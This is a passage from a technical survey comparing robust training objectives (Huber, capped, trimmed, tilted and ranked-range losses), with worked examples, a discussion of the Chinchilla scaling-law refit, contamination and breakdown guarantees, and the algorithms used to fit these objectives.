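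In larger data sets, trimming affects the most confident predictions first. Suppose one group of 100 people has 90 yes outcomes and another has 60, and the model fits a separate probability for each group. Trimming the ten largest of the 200 losses removes all ten no outcomes from the first group. The estimate for that group rises from 0.9 to 1, while the estimate for the other stays at 0.6.

The flexibility claim is therefore only partly right. Hu and colleagues want to leave the individual loss unchanged because it is relevant to the application. But the log loss gives accurate probabilities only when it is averaged over all examples, so that yes and no outcomes count in proportion to how often they occur. Trimming changes those proportions. Similarly, the best fit under squared error is normally the mean of all the examples, but after trimming it is the mean of only those retained. A cap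 that drops the same examples has the same effect, so neither approach is better on this point.

### When the robust loss is the natural choice

Scaling laws for language models are a case where the changed individual loss came first. They predict a model's final loss from its number of parameters N and the number of tokens D (words or pieces of words) in its training. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and fitted the formula

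L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

Each example in this fit is a whole training run. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the five constants by minimising the Huber loss between the logarithms of the predicted and observed losses. Their threshold of δ = 0.001 corresponds to an error of about 0.1%. With larger thresholds, the formula fitted the small runs too closely and predicted larger, held-out runs poorly. Smaller thresholds made no difference. This is expected if most errors already exceed 0.001, because the Huber loss then acts almost like the absolute error.

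Nothing in this application favours the squared error. The purpose is to predict large runs from small ones, and Hoffmann and colleagues chose the loss that did this well. There is also no obvious number of runs to trim, because the small runs are valid data that the formula describes less accurately. The Huber loss limits their influence without discarding them. However, Hoffmann and colleagues report that the fit effectively treated low-compute runs as outliers, which led it to recommend smaller models than their two other methods did.

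Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 245 of the runs from a published figure and repeated the fit. They left out five runs with very few tokens per parameter, where the loss was up to 70% higher than for models with similar compute, and then checked what happened with those runs included:

| | Hoffmann and colleagues | Refit without the five runs | Refit with all 245 runs |
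|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.693 | 1.817 | 1.89 |
| A | 406 | 482 | 463 |
| α | 0.339 | 0.348 | 0.345 |
| B | 411 | 2,085 | 12,530 |
| β | 0.285 | 0.366 | 0.452 |
| Best number of tokens per parameter | about 70 | about 20 | about 26 |

Hoffmann and colleagues' original estimates conflicted with the 20 tokens per parameter they had used to train their Chinchilla model. Their confidence interval for one exponent ran only from 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that an interval that narrow would take about 600,000 training runs.

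The cause was partly the way the original authors had combined the losses. The published formula adds up the Huber losses, but the authors confirmed that they had averaged them instead. The sum and the average have the same minimum. Averaging over 400 runs, however, makes the objective and its slopes 400 times smaller, and the optimiser stopped before reaching the minimum. It also stopped early each time the authors refitted the formula to resampled data, so the estimates hardly moved and the confidence interval came out far too narrow. (Rounding made the published formula fit even worse: using 0.28 for β instead of 0.2849 raises the data term by about 13% for a typical data set.)

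The Huber loss offers little protection against leverage points, such as the five excluded runs, whose ratios of tokens to parameters are extreme. These runs make up 2% of the data and the Huber loss bounds their pull, yet including them raises β from 0.366 to 0.452 and its standard error from 0.02 to 0.05. Besiroglu and colleagues in effect combined both approaches by trimming these five runs by hand and fitting the rest with a robust individual loss.

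A changed individual loss can also define a useful probability density. Besiroglu and colleagues used a density proportional to exp(−Huber loss), with an adjustable scale, to compare the two sets of estimates with a likelihood-ratio test. The test rejected the original estimates even without the rounding. A trimmed sum doesn't give each run its own density, so it isn't well suited to this test.

The method is still standard. *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) describes the Huber loss on logarithms with δ = 0.001 as the most common choice for fitting scaling laws, and *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) follows Besiroglu and colleagues' procedure with models trained on repeated or paraphrased data. The convexity of the Huber loss helps less here than in linear regression, because the scaling formula isn't linear in its constants.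 On four real data sets in *Ambiguous Fits*, the usual search from many starting points ended with a fitting loss 2% to 180% above the minimum.

Least squares has an exact solution and no settings to choose, so *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) uses it for some formulas and the Huber loss for others. The choice of loss can make only a modest difference. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) fits 217 of the Chinchilla runs both ways, and the exponent for how fast the best model size grows with compute is 0.567 with the squared error and 0.557 with the Huber loss. In *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026), the Huber fit predicted one set of held-out runs better than the squared-error fit, with an average Huber loss of 0.000090 against 0.000106, and did about equally well on another, with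 0.000098 against 0.000099. Measuring the errors with the Huber loss somewhat favours the Huber fit, and the two fits also used different optimisers.

Researchers also continue to remove runs by hand. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) tries thresholds from 0.01 down to 0.000001 and chooses 0.001, but it also excludes the runs with the least training data. The losses of those runs were still falling when training ended, and including them made the fit unstable.

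## How much corruption, and of what kind, can each approach withstand?

A single extreme input can ruin a Huber fit, while a capped or trimmed loss can prevent it from affecting the fit. If only the responses are corrupted and their errors don't depend on the inputs, minimising the Huber loss can recover the right coefficients even when most responses are wrong. Many guarantees for capped and trimmed losses hold only for the exact minimiser, which may be hard to compute.

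### One leverage point

Take ten good points at (1, 1) and one bad point at (1000, 0), and fit a line through the origin with slope θ. The good points all lie on the line with slope 1. The table gives the best slope under several objectives, with half the squared error as the individual loss except in the second row:

| Objective | Best slope |
|---|---|
| Average | 0.00001 |
| Average of Huber losses, δ = 1 | 0.00001 |
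| Maximum | 0.001 |
| Average of losses capped at any c below 4.99 | 1 |
| Trimmed average, m = 1 | 1 |
| Tilted loss, t = −1 | 1 |

At the Huber slope, the error on the bad point is only 0.01 and the error on each good point is just under 1. No error exceeds δ, so the Huber fit is the same as the least-squares fit. A smaller δ wouldn't help. Each point's pull on the slope is its clipped error times its input, so the ten good points together can pull with at most 10δ, while the bad one can pull with 1,000δ. If the bad point moves to (1000, 1,000,000), the Huber slope becomes 999.99999. Pensia, Jog and Loh (2020), in *Robust regression with covariate filtering*, recall the classical result behind this: one example that is bad in both input and response can have an unlimited effect on a fit with a convex loss such as the Huber loss or the absolute error.

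At a slope of 1, the original bad point has a loss of 500,000 and the good points have none. Trimming one loss therefore gives a total of zero, which no other slope achieves. With a cap of c, the total is c at a slope of 1 and about 5 near a slope of 0, where the ten good points each have a loss of about ½. If c is above 5, fitting the bad point gives a lower total than fitting the good ones. The tilted loss has a similar limit. Its t must be below about −0.21, which corresponds to a smooth cap at 4.7.

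Capping each example's loss withstands the leverage point because it limits how much one example can add to the objective. Aggregating the losses by their maximum sets no such limit, so it does not withstand the leverage point.

### Bad responses that have nothing to do with the inputs

The Huber loss does much better when the inputs are clean. Suppose the response is y = xᵀθ* + z, where θ* is the true coefficient vector and the error z is independent of x. The inputs have mean zero and variance 1, and no two are correlated. In this setting, called oblivious contamination, z is exactly zero for a share α of the examples and can be anything for the rest.

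The expected pull on the coefficients at θ* is the average of ψ(z)x, where ψ is the clipped error. Since z and x are independent, this equals the average of ψ(z) times the average of x. The average of x is zero, so the expected pull is zero even if every bad response is too high. The curvature of the expected loss at θ* is the share of examples with |z| below δ, which is at least α. Since the expected Huber loss is also convex, θ* is its only minimum. With enough data, the Huber fit approaches θ* for any fixed α above zero, including 10% or 1%.

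(An intercept has no such protection. Its input is always 1, so its average is not zero, and a majority of bad responses can shift it as they would shift a median.)

The same argument gives an estimate of how much data is needed. With n examples and p inputs, the random imbalance of the pulls is at most about δ√(p/n). Dividing by the curvature α bounds the error at about δ√(p/n)/α, so n must be large compared with p/α². The pulls in least squares also balance at θ*, but the error is proportional to the standard deviation of z, which can be very large or infinite.

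Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues (2025) ask in *Information-Computation Tradeoffs for Noiseless Linear Regression with Oblivious Contamination* whether a fast algorithm could work with less data. For normally distributed inputs, about p/α examples are enough to recover θ* exactly with unlimited computing time, but the best known fast algorithms need about p/α². With 100 inputs and 1% clean responses, these come to 10,000 and a million examples, ignoring constant factors.

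They give evidence that fast algorithms cannot avoid the square of 1/α. Their result covers statistical query algorithms, which use the data only through approximate averages. Such an algorithm must either use more averages than any polynomial in p or need a precision that takes about √p/α² examples, here 100,000. To prove this, they choose errors that look almost exactly like normal noise but lie on a grid with spacing proportional to α. About a share α of the errors are then exactly zero, but ordinary averages hardly reveal it. They conjecture that fast algorithms in fact need p/α² examples. If the clean responses also contain ordinary noise, every method needs that many, so fast algorithms are at no disadvantage.

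Against an adversary who can look at the inputs, the usual limit of 50% applies again, as Diakonikolas and colleagues note.

Corruption can depend on the inputs even without an adversary. Suppose a faulty sensor replaces some responses with pure noise. These responses don't rise with xᵀθ*, so their errors relative to the true line are negative where the line is high and positive where it is low. Their pulls on the fit therefore don't balance at θ*, and the fit shrinks towards zero.

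For example, suppose the true signal xᵀθ* and the replacement noise are both normal with standard deviation 1, and the noise in the clean responses has standard deviation 0.5. With 20% of the responses replaced and unlimited data, least squares shrinks the coefficients to 0.80 times their true values, the Huber loss with δ = 0.67 to 0.89 times, and trimming the largest 20% of squared errors to 0.98 times. Trimming is still biased because many of the bad responses have ordinary errors and stay in the fit.

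*Asymptotic Characterisation of Robust Empirical Risk Minimisation Performance* (Vilucchio, Troiani and colleagues, 2023) studies this kind of corruption when the numbers of examples and inputs grow together. It compares the squared, absolute and Huber losses, each with a penalty on large coefficients. When these fits fail to converge to the truth, the coefficient vector has the right direction but the wrong length. Correcting the length requires either knowing the true length or having a validation set without outliers. Tuning on contaminated data doesn't help, because the shrunken coefficients predict contaminated responses better.

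### Heavy tails

In heavy-tailed data, extreme values are genuine but frequent. Least squares is still right on average, but it is occasionally very wrong. Pensia and colleagues compare two bounds on the error that a fit exceeds with probability τ, when the noise has standard deviation σ. For least squares it can be as large as

σ√(p/(nτ)),

while the best methods achieve

σ√(p/n) + σ√(log(1/τ)/n).

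With one input and τ = 0.1%, the first bound is 31.6σ/√n and the second is 3.6σ/√n, again ignoring constants. Statisticians call the second kind of bound sub-Gaussian because large errors are about as rare as they would be with normally distributed noise.

Ding, Li and Xue (2024), in *New Empirical Process Tools and Their Applications to Robust Deep ReLU Networks*, prove a sub-Gaussian bound for neural networks trained with the Huber loss that holds even if the noise has infinite variance. Earlier theory for such networks required finite variance and a threshold δ that was small relative to the sample size. The new bound holds for all sufficiently large δ, which helps because people usually choose δ from the data and cannot be sure it falls in a narrow safe range. However, the bound is for the network with the lowest training loss, which training may not find.

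For tilted losses with a negative t, a short calculation shows why outliers have a limited effect. Let M be the average of exp(−|t|ℓ) over the clean data, so that the clean tilted loss is −log(M)/|t|. Each exponential lies between 0 and 1. If a share ε of the data becomes outliers, M changes to

(1 − ε)M + εq,

where q, the average over the outliers, is also between 0 and 1. Outliers with enormous losses have a q of practically zero and raise the tilted loss by −log(1 − ε)/|t|, or about 0.01/|t| for 1% contamination. The increase is the same for every model that fits the outliers very badly, so it doesn't affect which of those models is best. A model that fits the outliers perfectly has q = 1, which lowers its tilted loss by log(1 − ε + ε/M)/|t|. An attacker cannot gain more than that, however extreme the outliers are.

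Aminian, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization and Robustness of the Tilted Empirical Risk*, bound the gap between a model's expected loss on clean data and its tilted loss on the training set. Even without outliers, tilting biases the loss estimate downward by up to |t|κ² if the average squared loss is at most κ². A weaker tilt reduces this bias, and with n clean training examples, choosing |t| proportional to 1/√n makes the whole gap shrink at that rate. If the losses have only a finite moment of order 1 + s, for some s between 0 and 1, the rate is n^(−s/(1+s)).

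Contamination adds a term that, for small |t|, is proportional to the distance between the clean and contaminated distributions divided by |t|. This term grows as the tilt shrinks, so the best tilt is a compromise that stays away from zero however much data there is. The term also grows exponentially with the assumed limit on the size of the losses in the contaminated data. The calculation above needs no such limit, and assuming one already restricts how far outliers can move the plain average. The result is therefore better evidence of the trade-off in choosing t than of protection against arbitrarily large outliers. It holds for all the candidate models at once, assuming there are finitely many, so it also covers a model reached by stopping training early.

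### An adversary who changes inputs and responses

The strong attacker described by Diakonikolas and Kane can replace any share ε of the examples, including their inputs. The leverage example shows that the Huber loss alone cannot withstand this. Pensia and colleagues therefore add a step called covariate filtering, which removes suspicious inputs before fitting, without using the responses.

The filter assumes that the clean inputs have mean zero and identity covariance, so that they vary equally in every direction. It finds the direction in which the remaining inputs vary most. If the variance there is too high, some points far out in that direction must be causing it, and the filter removes points at random, with higher probability for those further out. It repeats this until no direction has much excess variance. On average, each round removes more bad points than good ones, so the total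 number of good points removed stays within a small multiple of εn.

In the leverage example, the average squared input is about 90,910, almost all of it from the bad point. Once a filter removes that point, the Huber loss gives a slope of 1. The same filter would also have removed a correct point at (1000, 1000), which would have been the most informative point in the data.

Pensia and colleagues' main insight is that classical methods work on the filtered data without modification. If every large subset of the inputs varies about equally in all directions, no small group of examples can dominate the fit through its inputs, so bounding the effect of the errors is enough. Besides identity covariance, they assume a known bound on the inputs' fourth moments and noise that is independent of the inputs. The filter also needs an upper estimate of ε.

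With more and more data, the filtered Huber fit does not become exact, but its error falls to a level that depends on ε. The table gives that level for several methods in units of the noise scale, leaving out constants. The last row comes from the work of You and Liu on the interval CVaR, which trims losses without filtering the inputs first:

| Method | Assumption on the clean data | Remaining error | At ε = 1% |
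|---|---|---|---|
| Filter, then Huber | normal inputs | ε√log(1/ε) | 0.02 |
| Filter, then Huber | inputs with bounded fourth moments | ε^(3/4) | 0.03 |
| Filter, then Huber | covariance known only within a factor of 2 | √ε | 0.10 |
| Filter, then trimmed squares | noise with finite fourth moment | ε^(1/4) | 0.32 |
| Interval CVaR, no filter | noise with finite fourth moment | √(pε) + ε^(1/4) | 0.42 for p = 1 |

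The last column is only a rough guide because the constants differ between rows, but changing the individual loss gives the better guarantee here once the filter has dealt with the leverage points. The trimmed fit can reach a similar guarantee with one more step. If θ₀ is a rough fit, the product of x and the error y − xᵀθ₀ has an average of θ* − θ₀ on clean data, which is exactly the correction to add to θ₀. Adding a robust estimate of that average makes the final error nearly as small as any method can achieve under these assumptions. Pensia and colleagues also analyse the absolute error, which has no threshold or trimming share to choose. Before the correction step, the error of the resulting fit stays at a constant multiple of the noise scale however small ε is.

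In their work on the interval CVaR, You and Liu ask whether trimming needs the filter. They show that the interval CVaR is qualitatively robust if and only if b < 1. This result concerns small changes to the data distribution, which may shift every example slightly and a small share of examples arbitrarily far.

The condition b < 1 is necessary because the largest losses stay in when b = 1. Suppose a tiny share of the data sits at one extreme input and has the response that some extreme θ predicts. Every moderate θ then has a large loss there. If the input is far enough out, that loss outweighs everything else, and the best fit has to move towards the extreme θ. The point at (1000, 1,000,000) moved the slope in this way in the first example.

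For linear regression, the main condition for b < 1 to be sufficient is that no plane through the origin has a share b or more of the inputs on it or extremely close to it. A rare feature can violate this condition. Suppose a feature is zero in 96% of the examples and training trims 5%. Training could then drop the 4% of examples that have the feature, and the feature's coefficient could take any value without affecting the retained losses. It is therefore risky, even without an attacker, to trim a larger share of examples than the share that has the rarest important feature.

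You and Liu then bound the error for the strong attacker. In linear regression with identity covariance, the interval CVaR fit is, with probability of about 1 − τ, within a constant multiple of

σ√p · √(p/n + ε + log(1/τ)/n) + σₖ(ε + log(1/τ)/n)^(1/2 − 1/k)

of θ*. Here k is the order of a finite moment of the noise, above 2, and σₖ is the corresponding scale. The trimmed share has to exceed ε by a clear margin but stay of the same order.

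The proof compares any candidate θ with the true θ*. At θ*, trimming can remove all the bad examples that fit badly, so every retained loss is below some moderate level H. Replacing εn examples can therefore give a wrong θ an advantage of only about εnH over θ*, even if it fits all the bad examples perfectly. A wrong θ also has larger losses on the good examples, and if it is far from θ*, this increase exceeds the advantage. The argument doesn't depend on the inputs of the bad examples, so no filter is necessary. It also works for polynomial, exponential and other nonlinear models, whereas the theory of the filter relies on linear regression.

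The theorem's requirements become stricter as the number of inputs, p, grows. It allows contamination only up to a constant divided by the average of ‖x‖⁴, which is p² + 2p for normal inputs. Going from 10 inputs to 100 lowers this limit by a factor of 85. The required sample size grows roughly with p³, compared with p log p for the filtered methods. You and Liu make a good case that the filter is unnecessary for problems with few inputs, but the filtered methods have much stronger guarantees when there are many.

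The filter also makes the fit easier to compute. In the leverage example, the least-squares slope of 0.00001 gives a loss of 0.00005 on the bad point and almost 0.5 on each good one. If a search starts there and trims one example, it removes a good point, and refitting moves the slope to 0.000009, where it stays. The exact trimmed fit has a slope of 1, but this search never reaches it. You and Liu's bound holds for the exact minimiser. For trimmed squares, Pensia and colleagues instead use convergence results for an algorithm that alternates between trimming and refitting, and show that filtered inputs meet the conditions for it to succeed. The filtered Huber fit is even easier to compute because its objective is convex.

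### Flipped labels in classification

Random label noise can seriously harm a linear classifier trained with a convex loss, even though the noise doesn't change which classifier has the lowest 0–1 loss. Long and Servedio (2009), in *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters*, consider losses, such as the logistic loss, that are convex, smooth and non-increasing in the margin, slope downwards at zero, and approach zero for large margins. For any such loss and any noise rate strictly between 0 and one half, they construct four examples that a linear classifier can separate perfectly, but the linear classifier that minimises the average loss under noise misclassifies two of them.

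All four examples have the label +1. One is at (1, 0), two are at (γ, −γ) and one is at (γ, 5γ), where γ is a small number that depends on the loss and the noise rate. The weights (1, 0) classify all of them correctly. Now let each label flip with a probability of 10%, and set γ = 0.05. The table gives the weights that minimise the expected loss for three losses, and the resulting margin of the two examples at (0.05, −0.05):

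| Loss | Best weights | Margin at (0.05, −0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic | (2.92, 3.54) | −0.03 |
| Hinge | (1, 3.8) | −0.14 |
| Hinge, capped at 2 | (20, 0), among others | 1 |

With 10% flips, the expected logistic loss on an example is lowest at a margin of about 2.2. The first weight would have to be 44 to give the three small examples that margin on its own. The example at (1, 0) would then have a margin of 44, and its flipped copy would have a loss of 44. Training avoids this loss by keeping the first weight small and raising the second. That helps the example at (0.05, 0.25) more than it hurts each of the two at (0.05, −0.05), which are misclassified as a result.

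The theorem doesn't cover the hinge loss, which has a kink at a margin of 1, but the hinge loss fails on these points too. The capped hinge loss succeeds because the loss on a flipped copy is at most 2, so a classifier can have a large margin on the first example without a large loss on its flipped copies. Trimming works as well. If the sample contains 36 correct copies and 4 flipped ones, trimming four losses from a classifier with weights (w, 0) and a large w removes all the flipped copies and leaves a loss close to zero. Long and Servedio prove that common versions of early stopping and of limits on the size of the weights don't solve the problem for convex losses.

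This is consistent with the earlier result that minimising the hinge or logistic loss leads to the best classifier, because that result assumes the model can choose each example's score separately. Such a model would give every example here a margin of 2.2 under the logistic loss. Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2023), in *Random Classification Noise does not defeat All Convex Potential Boosters*, trace the failure to the linear model instead of the loss. A more flexible model with a convex loss can therefore avoid the failure, as can a linear model with a non-convex loss.

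### An adversary in classification

For the robust SVM that trims a share μ of the training examples, Kanamori and colleagues calculate the breakdown point exactly. They define it as the largest share of bad examples that leaves the classifier's size bounded. In the notation of the ranked range, their SVM averages the losses between ranks μn and νn, where n is the number of examples. Let r be the share of the smaller class in the clean data. If the similarity measure between inputs (the kernel) is bounded, as the common Gaussian kernel is, the breakdown point is μ when

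μ < r/2 and ν − μ ≤ 2(r − 2μ),

and lower than μ when the second inequality fails.

The second condition ensures that enough good examples remain in each class that the attacker cannot force the SVM to rely on bad ones. Because the method limits the weight of each example, the SVM's solution has to combine at least (ν − μ)n/2 examples from each class. The smaller class starts with rn examples. The attacker can replace μn of them, and trimming may mistakenly remove another μn good ones, which leaves (r − 2μ)n good examples to meet that minimum.

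If the smaller class has 40% of the examples and μ = 10%, ν can be as high as 50%. If the smaller class has only 10%, μ must stay below 5%, and at μ = 4%, ν can only be as high as 8%. Class balance therefore limits how much corruption trimming can handle, even if the user knows the exact number of outliers. With an unbounded kernel, such as the linear kernel, the classifier's intercept has the full guarantee only if ν − μ also exceeds 2μ.

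The theorem applies to the exact minimiser of a non-convex objective. The algorithm Kanamori and colleagues use is only guaranteed to reach a stationary point, where the breakdown result may not hold.

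## How are these objectives trained, and how are their settings chosen?

With a linear model, training with the Huber loss can reach the best fit from any starting point because the objective is convex. Capped, trimmed and ranked-range objectives are not convex. Most algorithms for them alternate between choosing which examples to count and refitting the model, and they may stop at a fit that isn't the best. The right settings depend on how large the losses of good examples are or on how many outliers there are, and users rarely know either in advance.

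### Convex and non-convex problems

A common way to fit a model with the Huber loss is to repeat weighted least squares, each time giving an example with error r a weight of min(1, δ/|r|). For the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 100 with δ = 1.5, the estimate starts at the ordinary mean of 22, moves to 8.3, 4.2, 3.3 and 3.05, and approaches 3.

Exact trimming means finding the best subset of n − m examples. With 100 examples and m = 10, there are about 17 trillion subsets. If the model is a single number and the loss is the squared error, checking 11 of them is enough, because the best 90 values are always consecutive in sorted order. Models with many parameters have no such shortcut. Yuan and Liang (2020) note in *Learning Entangled Single-Sample Distributions via Iterative Trimming* that the exact trimmed estimator typically takes exponential time to compute.

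Antonante and colleagues prove that even approximate solutions to truncated least squares and minimally trimmed squares can be too hard to compute. In their theorem, an approximate solution may reject more measurements than the best one, by a factor that grows with the size of the data, and may leave a larger error on the rest. Under a conjecture similar to P ≠ NP, no algorithm can find such a solution for every data set in quasi-polynomial time, which grows faster than any polynomial but more slowly than an exponential. This holds even if the algorithm is given the number of outliers and the other measurements fit perfectly. Exact trimming with the right m would solve that problem, so it is at least as hard.

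These are worst cases, and many real data sets are easier. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, point out that NP-hard problems can be tractable in practice. They cite analyses showing that better algorithms and hardware have made solvers for mixed-integer programs a thousand to a million times faster since the early 2000s. The exact solutions for ramp loss problems with up to 500 observations are from 2011, so current solvers can probably handle larger problems. For most training sets, though, people use local methods.

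### Alternating between fitting and trimming

Yuan and Liang analyse the simplest local method. To estimate a mean, it works as follows:

1. Start with the mean of all the points.
2. Keep the share α of the points closest to the current estimate.
3. Take the mean of those points as the new estimate, and return to step 2.

For other models, step 2 keeps the examples with the smallest losses and step 3 refits the model to them. Neither step can increase the trimmed loss, and there are finitely many subsets, so the procedure eventually converges. It may converge to a poor fit, as in the earlier example with a leverage point.

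Yuan and Liang assume that all the points have the same true mean but different noise levels. They prove that with α of at least 4/5, each round halves the distance to the true mean, up to an added term that depends on the noise in the least noisy share α of the points. The noisiest fifth can be as noisy as it likes. Each noisy point that remains has displaced a good point at least as far from the current estimate, which limits the harm it can do. The resulting factor per round is at most

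2(1 − α)/α,

which is ½ at α = 4/5 and reaches 1 at α = 2/3, where the argument stops working. The proof uses no property of the noisy points, so it would also work for arbitrary outliers.

The number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the initial error, and the total running time is nearly proportional to the size of the data. But the bound on the final error doesn't shrink as the sample grows, and Yuan and Liang leave open whether a better bound is possible. They prove a similar result for linear regression if the inputs are spread out enough in every direction.

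### The difference-of-convex algorithm

Hu and colleagues train AoRR with the difference-of-convex algorithm, or DCA. It treats AoRR, up to a constant factor, as the difference of two convex functions: the sum of the k largest losses and the sum of the m largest. Each iteration has three steps:

1. Sort the losses at the current θ and add up the gradients of the m largest.
2. Replace the sum of the m largest losses by the linear function that has this gradient and the same value at the current θ.
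3. Minimise the sum of the k largest losses minus this linear function, using the threshold formula and gradient steps on one randomly chosen example at a time.

Step 3 solves a convex problem, minimising an upper bound on the original objective that equals the objective at the current θ. DCA is therefore a majorisation–minimisation algorithm, like self-paced learning, and step 3 never increases the objective.

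On the same five numbers, with m = 1 and k = 5, DCA starts at θ = 22. The gradient of the outlier's loss there is −78, so step 3 minimises the total loss on all five numbers plus 78θ. This gives θ = 6.4, and further iterations give 3.28, 2.66 and 2.53. Alternating trimming reaches 2.5 in one round because it removes the outlier's loss. DCA takes longer because it cancels the outlier's gradient only at the current θ, and the gradient is no longer fully cancelled once θ changes.

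DCA converges to a critical point, which need not be the best fit, though Hu and colleagues cite earlier work that it often finds a global solution. They give its cost as

O(T(n log n + L))

for T outer iterations with L gradient steps each. The n log n comes from sorting, which ordinary training doesn't need.

One reviewer of the conference paper by Hu and colleagues complained that the amount of computation AoRR requires appeared only in the supplement and seemed significant next to that of the average loss, especially for large data sets. Searching for good values of k and m would add to it. The reviewer added that without outliers AoRR has no advantage over the top-k average but still needs more computation. The reply did not resolve the concern, and the reviewer still wanted a comparison with the computation that existing robust methods require. The journal version states AoRR's computational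 requirements in its main text.

### Separating the ranks from the model

Xiao, Ge and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Framework for Rank-based Loss Minimization*, propose a different algorithm for linear classifiers. It uses the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), which splits a problem into easier parts and gradually makes their solutions agree. One part is the model's weights w. The other is a list z with one score per example, which may at first differ from the scores the model actually gives. Each iteration does the following:

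1. With w fixed, choose z to minimise the rank-based loss plus a penalty for differing from the model's scores.
2. With z fixed, choose w so that the model's scores come close to z. If training penalises the squared size of the weights, this is a least-squares problem with an exact solution.
3. Update the multipliers, which push the two sets of scores together.

The first step reduces to a convex problem if the individual loss increases with the score. In that case, some optimal z has the same order as the scores it must stay close to, so one sort fixes the rank and weight of every example. Without a fixed order, changing the scores could change the ranks and make the problem non-convex. The pool adjacent violators algorithm solves the convex problem by first optimising each score separately. It then merges neighbouring scores that are in the wrong order into blocks with a common value, until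 the whole list is in order.

Xiao and colleagues prove that the method satisfies the first-order conditions for a minimum to within ε after about 1/ε² iterations, under conditions on the multipliers or on the smoothness of the penalty on the weights. A variant for penalties with kinks needs about 1/ε⁴. Local minima also satisfy these conditions, so here too the fit may not be the best. The table gives their results for AoRR with the logistic loss:

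| Data set | DCA, seconds | ADMM, seconds | DCA, final objective | ADMM, final objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monk | 46.7 | 3.2 | 0.586 | 0.0025 |
| Australian | 53.9 | 3.5 | 0.692 | 0.0011 |
| Phoneme | 116.2 | 55.4 | 0.685 | 0.0031 |
| Titanic | 51.8 | 41.0 | 0.691 | 0.0027 |
| Splice | 63.9 | 17.6 | 0.691 | 0.0018 |

ADMM was faster than DCA every time, but the DCA runs in this comparison were probably badly tuned. On four of the five data sets, DCA ended with a logistic loss of almost exactly ln 2, or 0.693, which is the loss of a classifier that gives every example a score of zero. Hu and colleagues trained working classifiers with DCA on the same five data sets.

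The ADMM method requires an individual loss that is monotone in the margin, which rules out the squared loss. Xiao and colleagues say that pooling may become slow for large samples, and suggest a version that works on small batches.

### Training on small samples of the data

Large models usually train by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the model using one example or a small batch at a time. Averaging over a batch doesn't protect against outliers. A method from 2020, min-k-loss SGD, instead draws k examples at random, computes their losses, and updates the model on the one with the smallest loss. (This k is a sample size, unlike the rank k in AoRR.)

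*Quantile-based Loss Filtering for Outlier-Robust Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Haddock, Ma and Rebrova, 2026) generalises this rule. Its quantile-k-loss SGD also draws k examples, but it keeps the fraction q with the lowest losses and updates on one of these at random. Setting q = 1/k gives min-k-loss SGD, and q = 1 gives ordinary SGD. The method selects again at every step, so it never permanently discards an example.

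Training can stall if every step uses the example with the smallest loss, because the model often already fits that example and its gradient is close to zero. Suppose k = 5, so that every step compares the losses of all five numbers. From θ = 22, the number 4 has the smallest loss and continues to have it as θ falls, so θ moves to 4 and stays there. With q = 0.8, each step instead uses one of the four good numbers at random, and the steps move θ towards 2.5 on average. Smaller samples make the minimum rule less prone to stalling, since the best-fitted example is often not in the sample.

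Haddock and colleagues prove linear convergence, meaning that the expected squared distance to the solution shrinks by at least a fixed factor per step. If the whole data set contains s outliers, the theorem requires that:

- qk > s, so the selected examples always include good ones;
- (1 − q)k > s, so some good examples always lie above the cut-off;
- the good examples have smooth, convex losses that are all zero at the solution;
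- the outliers' losses are smooth and never negative;
- the average loss of any sufficiently large group of good examples is curved enough in every direction to outweigh the occasional step on an outlier;
- the step size is small enough.

The selected examples may include outliers, but only ones whose loss is no higher than the cut-off. Near the solution, good examples have small losses, and since some of them are above the cut-off, the cut-off is small too. When a smooth, non-negative loss is small, its gradient is also small, so a step on a selected outlier does little harm.

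If any r good examples are enough to determine the model, the first two conditions call for a sample size of roughly

k ≥ max{ (s + r)/q, s/(1 − q) }.

For a cubic polynomial (r = 4) and 10 outliers, q = 0.5 requires k = 28, whether the data set has 200 examples or a million. But if the outliers are a fixed share of the data, k must grow with the data set. With 5% outliers among 50,000 examples, the method would compute about 5,000 losses for each update on a single example. Haddock and colleagues suggest that future versions could average the gradients of all the selected examples, since the method has already computed their losses.

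When k is smaller than s, a sample can consist entirely of outliers. Haddock and colleagues then prove convergence only to within a certain distance of the solution, which depends on how likely an update is to use an outlier. If all good losses are smaller than all bad ones and p is the share of good examples, this probability is at most

exp(−2k(p − q)²), for q < p.

With p = 0.9 and k = 20, the bound is 0.17% for q = 0.5 but 67% for q = 0.8. Raising k to 500 lowers the bound for q = 0.8 to 0.005%. A lower q is therefore safer, but the updates may make less progress.

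In the experiments, the best q was usually close to the share of good examples. The linear convergence theorem never covers this choice, because if 1 − q equals s/n, its second condition requires k to exceed n.

### What each setting requires

The table lists what determines the main settings and how one can choose them:

| Setting | What determines it | How to choose it |
|---|---|---|
| Huber threshold δ | Typical size of a good example's error | Estimate the scale together with the model |
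| Cap c | Largest loss a good example can have | Robust scale estimate or clean examples |
| Number trimmed, m | Number of outliers | Prior knowledge, search or clean examples |
| AoRR's lower rank, k | How many well-fitted examples to leave out | Search |
| Fraction kept in SGD, q | Share of good examples | Prior knowledge or search |
| Tilt t | Scale of the losses and the gap between good and bad | Search |

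A negative tilt t acts as a smooth cap on the loss at 1/|t|, so an estimate of the cap c also gives −1/c as a starting point for the search over t.

Leaving out more examples never increases the total training loss, so m has to be chosen using separate validation data rather than the training objective. If the validation data also contain outliers, choosing m this way may favour settings that make the model predict the outliers well.

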